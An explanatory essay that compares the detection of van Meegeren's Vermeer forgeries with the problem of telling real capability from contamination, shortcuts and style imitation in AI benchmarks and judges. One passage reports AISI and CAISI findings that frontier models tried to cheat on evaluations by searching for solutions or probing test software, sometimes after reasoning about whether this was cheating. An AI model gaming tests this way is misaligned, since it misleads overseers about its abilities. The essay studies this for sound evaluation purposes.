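# Art forgery detection and the problem of telling real capability from imitation in AI evaluations

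## Background: forged paintings and test scores

Art forgery detection means finding out whether the artist named on a picture's label painted it, and when it was painted. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when a system gives a right answer, because they have to find out whether it has the skill the answer suggests or reached the answer some other way. One Dutch case of the 1930s and 1940s involved several of the methods that art historians and chemists use on doubtful pictures.

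Critics dismissed the work of the painter Han van Meegeren (1889–1947) as old-fashioned. He later said that he set out to prove his worth by making "a perfect seventeenth-century canvas", and he chose to imitate Johannes Vermeer. According to the reference website Essential Vermeer, he spent four years on the technique. He scraped most of the paint off a genuine old picture but kept its network of cracks, mixed his own pigments with a synthetic resin, and baked the canvas until the new paint was hard. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, the leading authority of the day, declared van Meegeren's *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* to be Vermeer's masterpiece, and about a year later it entered the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam. Van Meegeren went on to forge more Vermeers and two pictures in the manner of Pieter de Hooch. In all, he made more than seven million guilders, about two million dollars at the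 time.

One of the pictures, *Christ and the Adulteress*, went to Hermann Göring, commander of the German air force, who traded well over a hundred looted paintings for it. An Allied officer found it in May 1945 and traced the sale back to van Meegeren. The Dutch authorities arrested him for collaborating with the enemy, a charge that could carry the death penalty. After two weeks in prison, he said that the picture was not a Vermeer and that he had painted it himself, along with several other famous discoveries. Because he had a strong motive to say this, his word alone was weak evidence. The court therefore appointed an international committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, according to *Forgeries of Vermeer paintings* by RKD, the Dutch institute for art history. The committee's tests supported his claim. The prosecution replaced the collaboration charge with one of forgery, and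 in November 1947 the court sentenced him to a year in prison. He died the following month.

### Copies, new works and forgeries

A copy reproduces an existing picture. Artists have long made copies as an exercise, and nobody objects. A new work in another artist's style uses that artist's techniques and favourite subjects without repeating any one picture, and this is also legal. In *When Imitation is Not Flattery*, Stein cites the view of Jason Hernandez, a former US prosecutor, that even imitating a signature is legal as long as nobody makes a false claim about it.

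An object is a forgery when someone lies about its origin. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) adopts the philosopher Michael Wreen's definition, in which a forged XY is not a genuine XY, but someone presents it as one in order to deceive. X is a source, such as Vermeer or seventeenth-century Holland, and Y is a kind of object, such as a painting. A picture painted honestly can therefore become a forgery years later, when a dealer gives it a false history.

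A forger who copies a painting risks having the copy compared with the original. Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren*, a museum page on the case, shows a version of Dirck van Baburen's *The Procuress* that specialists now attribute to van Meegeren. Baburen's own painting hangs in Boston, so anyone can compare photographs of the two. When a forger invents a new composition, there is no original to check. The examiner can only compare the new work with the reference set, the pictures accepted as genuine, and judge whether the same artist could have painted it.

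The reference set for Vermeer is small. Stein gives thirty-four surviving paintings by most counts, and no known teacher or pupils. Van Meegeren's first attempts were interiors with a single figure, the kind of picture for which Vermeer is famous, and any museum visitor could compare them with real ones. He then invented an early, religious Vermeer, with a composition taken from Caravaggio. Museums had little to compare it with, and the unfamiliar subject helped to hide his weaknesses as a painter. It also appealed to scholars, many of whom already suspected that Vermeer had been to Italy. During the war, even the famous interiors were unavailable for comparison because museums had moved their collections into storage.

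By then, false Vermeers had got into the reference set. The art historian Arie Bob de Vries listed forty-three Vermeers in a 1939 book. In the 1948 edition, after the scandal led him to remove every work he doubted, he listed thirty-five.

### How a language model learns, and how a benchmark scores it

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues set out the usual way of building one. Developers begin by collecting an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. Then comes pretraining. The program receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and adjusts the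 program's parameters, the millions to trillions of numbers that determine its output. Over the whole body of text, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, Θ is the set of parameters, and P is the probability the model gives the correct token. The sum goes up whenever the correct token becomes more probable. It goes up just as much if the parameters have stored the passage word for word as if they have captured a rule that generates it. Developers remove duplicate pages from the data partly to discourage memorisation.

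After pretraining, the model continues text fluently but is still not much use for answering questions. Developers finetune it on a smaller collection of examples, such as instructions with good responses. Next they usually tune it to people's preferences. Human raters or another model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, many developers use an automatic verifier that gives +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. In this basic recipe, the reward is based on the output, and training strengthens whatever process inside the model produced a rewarded output.

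An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) divides a benchmark into a dataset, in which each item is labeled with the right response, and a metric, which turns a model's responses into a score. For multiple-choice questions, the metric is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Other benchmarks use different tasks or metrics. SWE-bench asks models to repair real software, and the metric Pass@K counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts is correct.

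The 87% score measures only how the system did on those thousand questions, but customers and journalists tend to read it as a measure of capability. Capability here means a system's ability to succeed across the range of tasks a claim covers, including tasks it has not encountered.

Suppose a benchmark asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. The options are 3 hours, 4 hours, 3 hours 35 minutes, and 5 hours. Three systems choose 3 hours 35 minutes. The first subtracts the times. The second reproduces the answer from a web page in its training data that contained the same question. The third picks the only option that mentions minutes, because the most exact option was usually right in the tests it trained on. All three score a point, and their answers don't show which system subtracted the times. If the arrival time is changed to 13:25 and every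 option includes minutes, the first system will answer 3 hours 45 minutes. The second may well repeat 3 hours 35 minutes, and the third can only guess.

Reproducing a stored answer and picking out the odd option are both forms of imitation, because the output looks competent but the process behind it fails on unfamiliar tasks. Stored answers result from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Developers who copy large parts of the web pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its problems. Collections of finetuning examples may contain items very similar to those in the test, and some developers add test items deliberately. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) separates exact copies from items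 with the same meaning and adds a third, much looser level, at which the training examples come from the same distribution as the test, like two random halves of one benchmark. Calling this third level contamination stretches the term a good deal, since people also acquire skills by practicing on similar questions.

The preference for the option with minutes is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test but is not the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network, the same general kind of program as a language model, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no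 better than random guessing when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned the shortcut of classifying the shapes by position instead of appearance. The first test could not have exposed this because its pictures shared the training pictures' arrangement. Developers commonly make a test set by splitting one collection of data at random, so any accidental regularity in the training data turns up in the test data too.

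Contamination resembles forgery by copying. The original is somewhere in the training data, and an examiner who could search that data might find it, although companies seldom disclose all of theirs. A shortcut is more like van Meegeren's forged religious Vermeer, because there is no original to find and the answer passes every comparison the examiner thought to make.

### Ways of examining a doubtful case

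Examiners of paintings and of AI systems have seven main methods between them. In connoisseurship, a trained expert attributes a work to an artist by looking at it and comparing it with accepted works, much as a human or AI judge reads a model's answer and decides how good it is. Examiners can also look for telling details, such as small habits that an imitator overlooks in a painting or stray cues that give away the answers in a test. A variant test changes the task, as with the later train, so that real skill still solves it but a memorised answer or shortcut does not. Dating establishes whether the pigments existed when the artist was alive, or whether the test existed when the developer collected the training data. Provenance is the record of where an object or training text came from and who has handled it. Examiners can also look beneath the surface. X-rays of van Meegeren's pictures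 showed that the visible cracks mostly did not continue below the surface, and interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a model's output. Finally, examiners can ask for new work and watch it being made, as the Dutch authorities did when they had van Meegeren paint one more "Vermeer" under guard.

### Who plays the forger

Wreen's definition of forgery requires somebody who intends to deceive. In AI that person is often missing.

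The nearest equivalents to art forgers are developers who manipulate a score on purpose. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the term "benchmark gaming" for strategic steps to raise a model's leaderboard rank, and gives the motive that a higher rank is associated with wider commercial adoption. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who told an interviewer that the results for the company's 2025 Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers.

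Scores can also drift upwards without anyone cheating. Contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025). A popular benchmark also has a slower effect, as researchers keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the others until the remaining techniques suit that benchmark in particular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a similar worry about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between two models' answers. It has no answer key to leak, but companies can still tune their models to it. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, argues that whether developers knowingly use test data matters less than whether the field values scores in a way that rewards contamination.

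Training applies the same pressure with no person involved, because it keeps whatever works on the training data. Position was enough to separate the stars from the moons, so the network learned position, and it would be odd to accuse it of fraud. A better comparison than van Meegeren's forgeries is a copy that a student paints as an honest exercise and somebody else later sells as an original.

Newer models make the question harder because they can take actions during a test. AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, gave models hacking exercises with explicit limits and reported the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it examined sometimes tried to get round the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for it. One of them, GPT-5.4, did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's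 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Successful cheating appears to be less common. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed past test records at CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, and found that 0.1% to 4.8% contained solutions that relied on cheating, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. They treat these figures as minimums.

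AISI's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model has a large influence on cheating. In some runs, though, the model took a step after its written reasoning discussed whether that step would count as cheating, which is harder to interpret as innocent. Breaking a known rule to finish a task is still different from trying to mislead the examiner about one's abilities, but an examiner who misses either will overrate the model.

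## What makes a capability real when the outputs look the same

A right answer can come from arithmetic, from memory or from a shortcut, and it looks the same in each case. Philosophers of art have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. They ask whether a forgery is a worse work of art than an original if nobody can see a difference between them. Their answers depend on how much of a picture's value they think comes from its appearance and how much from the way it was made. People disagree about AI capability in much the same way.

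### Two pictures that look alike

Museums usually take a picture down once they learn it is a forgery, although its appearance hasn't changed. Lessing (1965) argued in *What is wrong with a forgery?* that the problem is a lack of originality and has nothing to do with beauty. In his view, van Meegeren's *Emmaus* is as beautiful as it was when people thought Vermeer had painted it, but it lacks originality because Vermeer had worked out this new way of painting in the seventeenth century, long before van Meegeren took it over.

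In his 1979 essay *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton argues that originality doesn't separate forgeries from honest works. Van Meegeren gave the figures in his fake Vermeers heavy-lidded, sunken eyes that appear nowhere in Vermeer, so the eyes are original, even if they aren't very good. Dutton thinks the real fault of a forgery is that it misrepresents an achievement. He imagines a man called Smith who listens to a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, a set of very difficult piano pieces, and is dazzled by the speed and accuracy of the playing. Then a friend tells him that the pianist recorded the music at practice tempo and engineers sped it up. The sound is the same, but Smith had been admiring a feat of playing that nobody performed. He may come to admire the engineers instead, but for a different kind of achievement.

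Another of Dutton's examples is closer to a model that repeats stored answers. A musician announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed beforehand. The music is his own, but the audience wrongly believes he is making it up as he plays. Similarly, a model's answers may all be correct and come from the model, while people who read the score wrongly believe it worked the problems out during the test.

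How much this matters depends on what the listener wants. Someone who plays the speeded-up Liszt recording at a party loses nothing, but a concert organiser who books the pianist because of it may find that the pianist can't play that fast on stage. Dutton writes about understanding a work of art and doesn't discuss predicting the next concert, but people who use benchmarks to choose an AI system are nearly always in the organiser's position.

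In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman considered the hardest version of the problem, in which a viewer has an original and a forgery side by side and knows which is which, but can't see any difference. Goodman thought the two pictures already differed aesthetically for this viewer. *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) sets out his reasons. Knowing that one picture is a forgery is evidence that there may be a difference the viewer could learn to see. Looking at the pictures now therefore trains the viewer to see it, and this changes what the viewer looks for.

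*Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* explains how a fact about a picture's past can change how it looks, using an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton. He imagined a society that makes no paintings but does make "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that stick out from the wall in various ways. Picasso's picture looks violent to us, but these people would compare it with their reliefs and see an unusually flat guernica, which might look cold or lifeless. Knowing who made a picture likewise affects which other pictures a viewer compares it with.

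A changed experience isn't always informative, though. A comedian can make an audience hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria, but this teaches them nothing about the aria. Goodman answered that the new way of looking is justified if it leads towards telling the pictures apart. That doesn't cover perfect doubles, which nobody will ever be able to distinguish, but Goodman pointed out that looking can't establish that two pictures are perfect doubles, because someone may notice a difference later. Allesøe also objects that the difference Goodman describes may not be an aesthetic one, because sorting pictures by author is an archivist's job and doesn't explain why one picture is better.

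This objection has little force against an examiner of AI, who isn't trying to judge beauty. Suppose two models each score 87% on a benchmark, and the examiner learns that one of them was trained on the questions. The scores haven't changed, and the examiner can't yet name a task on which the models differ. But the examiner now has a good reason to look for one, starting with new questions of the same kind.

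### A machine that converses from a list

Unlike the finished paintings in Goodman's example, a model can keep producing answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asked whether a machine could respond correctly to everything and still lack intelligence. He was attacking a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the definition, making intelligence the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, plainly isn't intelligent.

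Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can only type so much in an hour. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it does the same with the three sentences so far and types the fourth. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any good joke it makes.

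Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for one grandmaster to move, makes the same move against the other, and then uses the reply against the first. Each grandmaster thinks Jones is brilliant, but the two are really playing each other.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works with a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and about a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives

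(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggests ways to make the list smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, or the programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree so that a shared opening appears only once. He admits that such tricks only postpone the problem.

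Another objection is that the list must run out eventually, while a person could keep talking. Block answers that people die, and that their memories may fill up before that. His critic can say that a person with unlimited memory and no boredom or death would go on indefinitely. But this is a claim about the parts of a mind and how they work, and the definition was supposed to mention only behaviour. Block responds similarly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested adding that an intelligent system must produce its replies without an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the work must not multiply with each extra step. Block points out that this requirement concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion.

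Block therefore concludes that a system could respond sensibly to every possible input and still lack intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. Anyone who agrees with him about the toaster should accept this. But the size objection is much stronger when an examiner is testing a real system than it is against Block's argument. No real system contains 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so one that answers sensibly for an hour on subjects the examiner has just chosen must be doing more than looking up whole conversations. It could still be using simple methods. Block thinks a hybrid of a modest store of conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people.

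### Three views and a model that multiplies

The size objection fails for narrow skills, because their tables can be small. Suppose a model correctly multiplies any two whole numbers of up to four digits, but gives wrong answers when either number has five. There are 10,000 whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions. At four bytes per answer, a complete table would take 400 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

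The model could therefore be a small version of Block's machine. It could also be doing long multiplication and losing track of the intermediate results when the numbers get longer. Either kind of model would give the same answers up to four digits. Whether either can multiply depends on what a capability is, and there are three common views.

The simplest view is that success on the test is enough. If the test contains only numbers of up to four digits, both models get full marks, so both count as able to multiply. An advantage of this view is that anyone can check the result without agreeing about what happens inside a model. But the verdict depends on which questions the examiner included, and a few five-digit problems would reverse it. A model that had memorised the answers to the test's thousand questions and could answer no others would also pass.

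Others hold that a real capability needs the right internal process. On this view, the long-multiplication model has the capability and the table model doesn't, whatever they score. This fits the intuition about Jones and his chess, but it is hard to say which processes are right. Storing answers can't be wrong in itself, because children learn the products up to 9 × 9 by heart, and long multiplication uses them at every step. Block doesn't insist on one correct process either. He thinks Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could be intelligent, and he rules out only processing as elementary as his machine's. He was also writing about thought in general, so it doesn't follow from his argument that a complete table can't multiply. A shopkeeper whose quantities and prices never go above 9,999 has no reason to prefer the long-multiplication model. Evidence about internal processes,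 when researchers can get it, still helps predict how a model will answer questions nobody has tried.

The remaining view is that success must carry over to the relevant new tasks, and the claim under test determines which tasks are relevant. "This model multiplies numbers of up to four digits" is true of both models, but not of the separate model that memorised a thousand questions. "This model multiplies whole numbers" isn't true of either of the two as they stand. A claim that a model "can do arithmetic" leaves the range open. The examiner has to state the range before testing, and people may disagree about it.

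Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a detailed account that mostly fits this last view. In one of their examples, a man called Kevin seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he gets every vase right. But he may have seen all these vases with their labels before and remembered them. He may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which in this batch happen to be the forgeries. Or he may be lucky. If any of these explanations is true, his success is not evidence that he can detect forgeries.

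Their definition is meant to exclude such coincidences. A model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying" to do the task, without assuming that it has intentions.

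An examiner can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. Suppose the task is to add 23 + 34. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to always output 57 will get the original question right but will still output 57 when the numbers change. The examiner discards such cases and measures how reliably the model succeeds in the rest.

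The table model passes this check up to four digits, provided it recognises the question in different wordings. Harding and Sharadin accept results like this. They say that if Kevin had memorised all Ming vases, it would be fair to credit him with the ability to detect forgeries, because his method would never fail.

Their account can also separate the two models. Because the definition requires success under at least one set of conditions, poor performance under another doesn't prove that the competence is missing. The examiner might let both models write out their working. If the long-multiplication model then gets five-digit problems right, it had that capability all along, even though the first test didn't show it. The table model has no working to write out and will still fail.

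Excluding answers where a model isn't trying can make it seem more capable than it is. Suppose a model correctly multiplies numbers of up to four digits but answers every five-digit problem with "too large". The examiner excludes the five-digit answers as cases of not trying because they stay the same when the numbers change. All the remaining answers are correct, so the model seems able to multiply whole numbers of any length. Harding and Sharadin warn against making claims about a domain in which a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. The examiner should report how many answers were excluded and which questions they came from, and should limit the claim to numbers of up to four digits.

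They also accept that behaviour won't always show which explanation of an output is best. For example, it is often unclear how far an examiner has to reword a question before a stored answer no longer helps.

### Where the comparison with forgery stops

Who painted a picture is a question about the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that Goodman called painting "autographic" because even the most exact copy isn't the genuine work. Only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*. Goodman called music "allographic" because an orchestra that plays the right notes from a modern printed score gives a genuine performance of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, whatever the history of that copy.

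A perfect forgery of a Vermeer is still a forgery even if nobody ever finds out, because Vermeer didn't paint it. Capability is more like music, where an accurate copy of a score is as genuine as the original. If someone copies all of a model's parameters to another computer, the copy can do whatever the original can do under the same conditions. Harding and Sharadin would count the two as one model, because they identify a model by its parameters and architecture. Even a model that learned entirely by imitating people's answers has a capability if it succeeds in every case that the claimed capability covers.

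Block objects to how simply his machine works. He says it would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to supply its responses. Authenticity in art, by contrast, depends on a work's history, so a canvas that matched a Vermeer by accident wouldn't be a Vermeer, however good it was.

Some claims about AI concern the past. If a company announces that its model discovered a proof, but the model copied it from its training data, the announcement is false even if the model is very good at finding proofs. Dutton's idea of a misrepresented achievement fits this case exactly. It fits less well when a customer only wants to know what the model will do next.

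If the original paint of a supposed Vermeer contains a pigment that nobody made until the twentieth century, Vermeer didn't paint it. Finding a benchmark's questions in a model's training data is much less decisive about capability. It makes the score weak evidence, but the model may still do well on new questions, just as a student who saw the exam paper in advance may also know the subject.

An examiner can ask an AI those new questions, while nobody can ask Vermeer for another picture. But whether Vermeer painted a picture doesn't depend on what anyone wants it for. Authorship can be complicated, and Allesøe mentions that Rembrandt signed pictures by his pupils, but who held the brush is a fact about the past. By contrast, whether Kevin can detect forgeries depends partly on where he works. Harding and Sharadin imagine an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has already seen. Kevin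 could do that job very well and then fail at the next auction house.

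## Judging by eye: experts, human raters and AI judges

A connoisseur examining a doubtful picture works mostly from memory and photographs of other pictures. The costumes, materials and general manner of painting suggest a country and a rough date, which narrows the list of possible artists. The connoisseur then studies how the painter drew hands and faces, applied the paint and handled light, and looks for an artist whose accepted works show the same habits. The nineteenth-century critic Giovanni Morelli built a method on small details such as ears. The connoisseur's conclusion is an opinion, which may appear in a certificate or an article. Most buyers can't check it themselves, so they rely on the expert's reputation.

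Irvin thinks it is reasonable for people to start by trusting a critic or an artist, because no fixed principles tell them how to judge unfamiliar art. They look for the qualities that this person admires, and they keep their trust only if they come to see those qualities for themselves. On this account, an undetected forgery does harm because it misleads people while they are still learning what to look for.

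### Bredius and the *Emmaus*

Abraham Bredius, a former director of the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague, had already accepted one van Meegeren forgery as genuine before he saw the *Emmaus*. The earlier forgery, *Gentleman and Lady at the Spinet*, from about 1932, borrowed its pose and furniture from known Dutch pictures and other elements from Vermeer's *Allegory of Faith*, which Bredius himself had discovered. According to Essential Vermeer, several galleries turned the picture down despite his certificate. The biographer Jonathan Lopez believes van Meegeren had by then learned to aim his forgeries at the tastes of particular experts.

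In 1937, van Meegeren gave the *Emmaus* to a lawyer, C. A. Boon, who believed it was genuine and showed it to Bredius in Monaco. Bredius had some doubts at first, but then announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*, calling the picture "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer".

The difference should have worried him, but the idea that the young Vermeer had visited Italy seemed to explain it. Vermeer's surviving work jumps from a few early pictures of stories and legends to the later interiors, and the *Emmaus* appeared to fill the gap. Van Meegeren gave it the blue and yellow, the broken bread and the white jug of Vermeer's mature work, so it resembled a Vermeer in the respects that experts could check. They had only one accepted biblical Vermeer to compare it with, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*.

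Essential Vermeer names five leading art historians who followed Bredius in accepting the picture. Their agreement added less evidence than it seemed to, because they already knew his opinion. Some people who looked for themselves saw problems. An agent of the dealer Joseph Duveen saw the *Emmaus* in Paris and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". When the Rijksmuseum later paid 1.3 million guilders for another van Meegeren, *The Washing of the Feet*, the curator Willy Auping wrote that everything in it was "just bad and crude", but he wrote this in his diary, where it could not influence the purchase.

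### Forgeries in the reference set

Once museums and scholars had accepted the *Emmaus*, they could compare other pictures with it. In 1941, an intermediary offered a dealer a *Head of Christ*, also by van Meegeren. Two museum directors, Dirk Hannema and David Röell, took it for Vermeer's study for the *Emmaus* because the two forgeries resembled each other.

The writer Edward Dolnick argues that each new fake broadened the idea of what a Vermeer could look like, so van Meegeren's task became easier as his work got worse. When later asked why he hadn't tried harder on *Isaac Blessing Jacob*, van Meegeren replied that "they sold just the same". By the end of 1943, the biblical pictures credited to Vermeer included one that scholars still accept and at least six by van Meegeren, so a new van Meegeren looked quite typical of Vermeer's religious work.

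In *Languages of Art*, Goodman described how people recognise an artist's style from the works they already accept as the artist's. Each van Meegeren accepted as a Vermeer therefore made his next forgery look more like a Vermeer. After van Meegeren confessed, scholars could sort the pictures into two groups. His forgeries then looked much like each other and not much like Vermeers, and with the right examples to compare, even people with little training could tell the two groups apart.

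Irvin argues that the damage went beyond Vermeer. Van Meegeren also forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so his own traits would have seemed to link all three artists. The hollow eyes in the *Emmaus* resemble those in photographs of 1930s celebrities, and critics may have admired the picture partly because it matched the taste of their decade. Removing the forgeries from display doesn't correct the beliefs people formed by looking at them. Scholars had to study the forgeries beside the originals to learn which of their ideas about Vermeer came from van Meegeren.

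### Models that learned to sound like ChatGPT

Paid raters of AI answers usually work much faster than a connoisseur and often know less about the subject. In early 2023, several groups finetuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models had gained any skill.

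The researchers finetuned three models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT, mostly ones that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the finetuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also used GPT-4, a stronger model, as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends.

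The results were very different on tests with fixed answers. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model got 20% right before it was trained on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT got 31%. The imitation models also did not improve on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, or on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also gave a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered the same prompts again. GPT-4 classed 57% of the original model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning technique in the same format as ChatGPT, with an opening overview, a list of differences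 and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the error.

Imitation did work on a narrower task. Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write roughly 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on them, its score rose from 20% to 27%. Starting with a larger model helped much more than adding conversations. They concluded that a small amount of finetuning mostly brings out what a model already knows, and that copying ChatGPT's abilities in general would take far more varied data.

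That conclusion suited the models and methods of 2023, but later developers started from stronger models and trained on better examples. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported finetuning open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which showed step-by-step reasoning generated with its R1 model. It discarded any reasoning examples that reached a wrong answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct answers, without R1's examples.

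The AIME problems had been public for almost a year, so either model might have seen some of them. But a fluent style couldn't have raised the scores, because the answer to every AIME problem is a whole number. Training on a stronger model's outputs can therefore transfer skill, at least when the outputs show how to solve the problem and the weaker model already knows enough to learn from them. An examiner who finds out that a model was trained to imitate another still has to test what it learned.

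### Length and layout in human votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own requests and vote without knowing which models wrote the two answers. The site's operators, who have since renamed it Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used for ranking players in sports and games. Each model has a strength β, and the probability that model A beats model B is

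P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If voters tend to prefer long answers, a wordy model gets a higher strength even when its answers are no more accurate.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described a correction called style control. It adds a term for the difference in length:

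P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

γ measures how strongly length affects votes across the whole site. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is about 0.02, but for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is about 0.33. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists. The computer estimates these effects together with the models' strengths, so each strength now estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

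The correction changed the rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gave it a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times the 0.029 for headings, which was the largest for any formatting feature. LMArena also had a model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time, while the number of emojis made almost no difference once the formula included the other features.

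Style control can also deny a model credit it deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning, which makes it longer and may also make it more accurate. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of its advantage comes from the extra words. Li and colleagues wanted to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of accuracy.

The formula also corrects only for features that somebody has thought to include. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also corrects for the time an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat, and found two more biases in them. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added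 a term to the formula for each bias. The next month it launched an AI agent leaderboard that also uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again.

### When a model does the judging

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often ask a language model to choose between two answers. These AI judges have some of the same biases as people, although newer ones are less biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them in about 541,000 judgments. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict, their measure of length bias, was below 0.011. They warn that this result comes from a single set of instructions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested length bias by padding answers with harmless filler. Its bias measure was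 0.547 for a very small judge and still about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

The order of the answers still affects some AI judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came very close to that, while Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen's verdicts were also among the most repeatable in the study, because it showed the same preference on every run. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence that a judge's verdicts are right.

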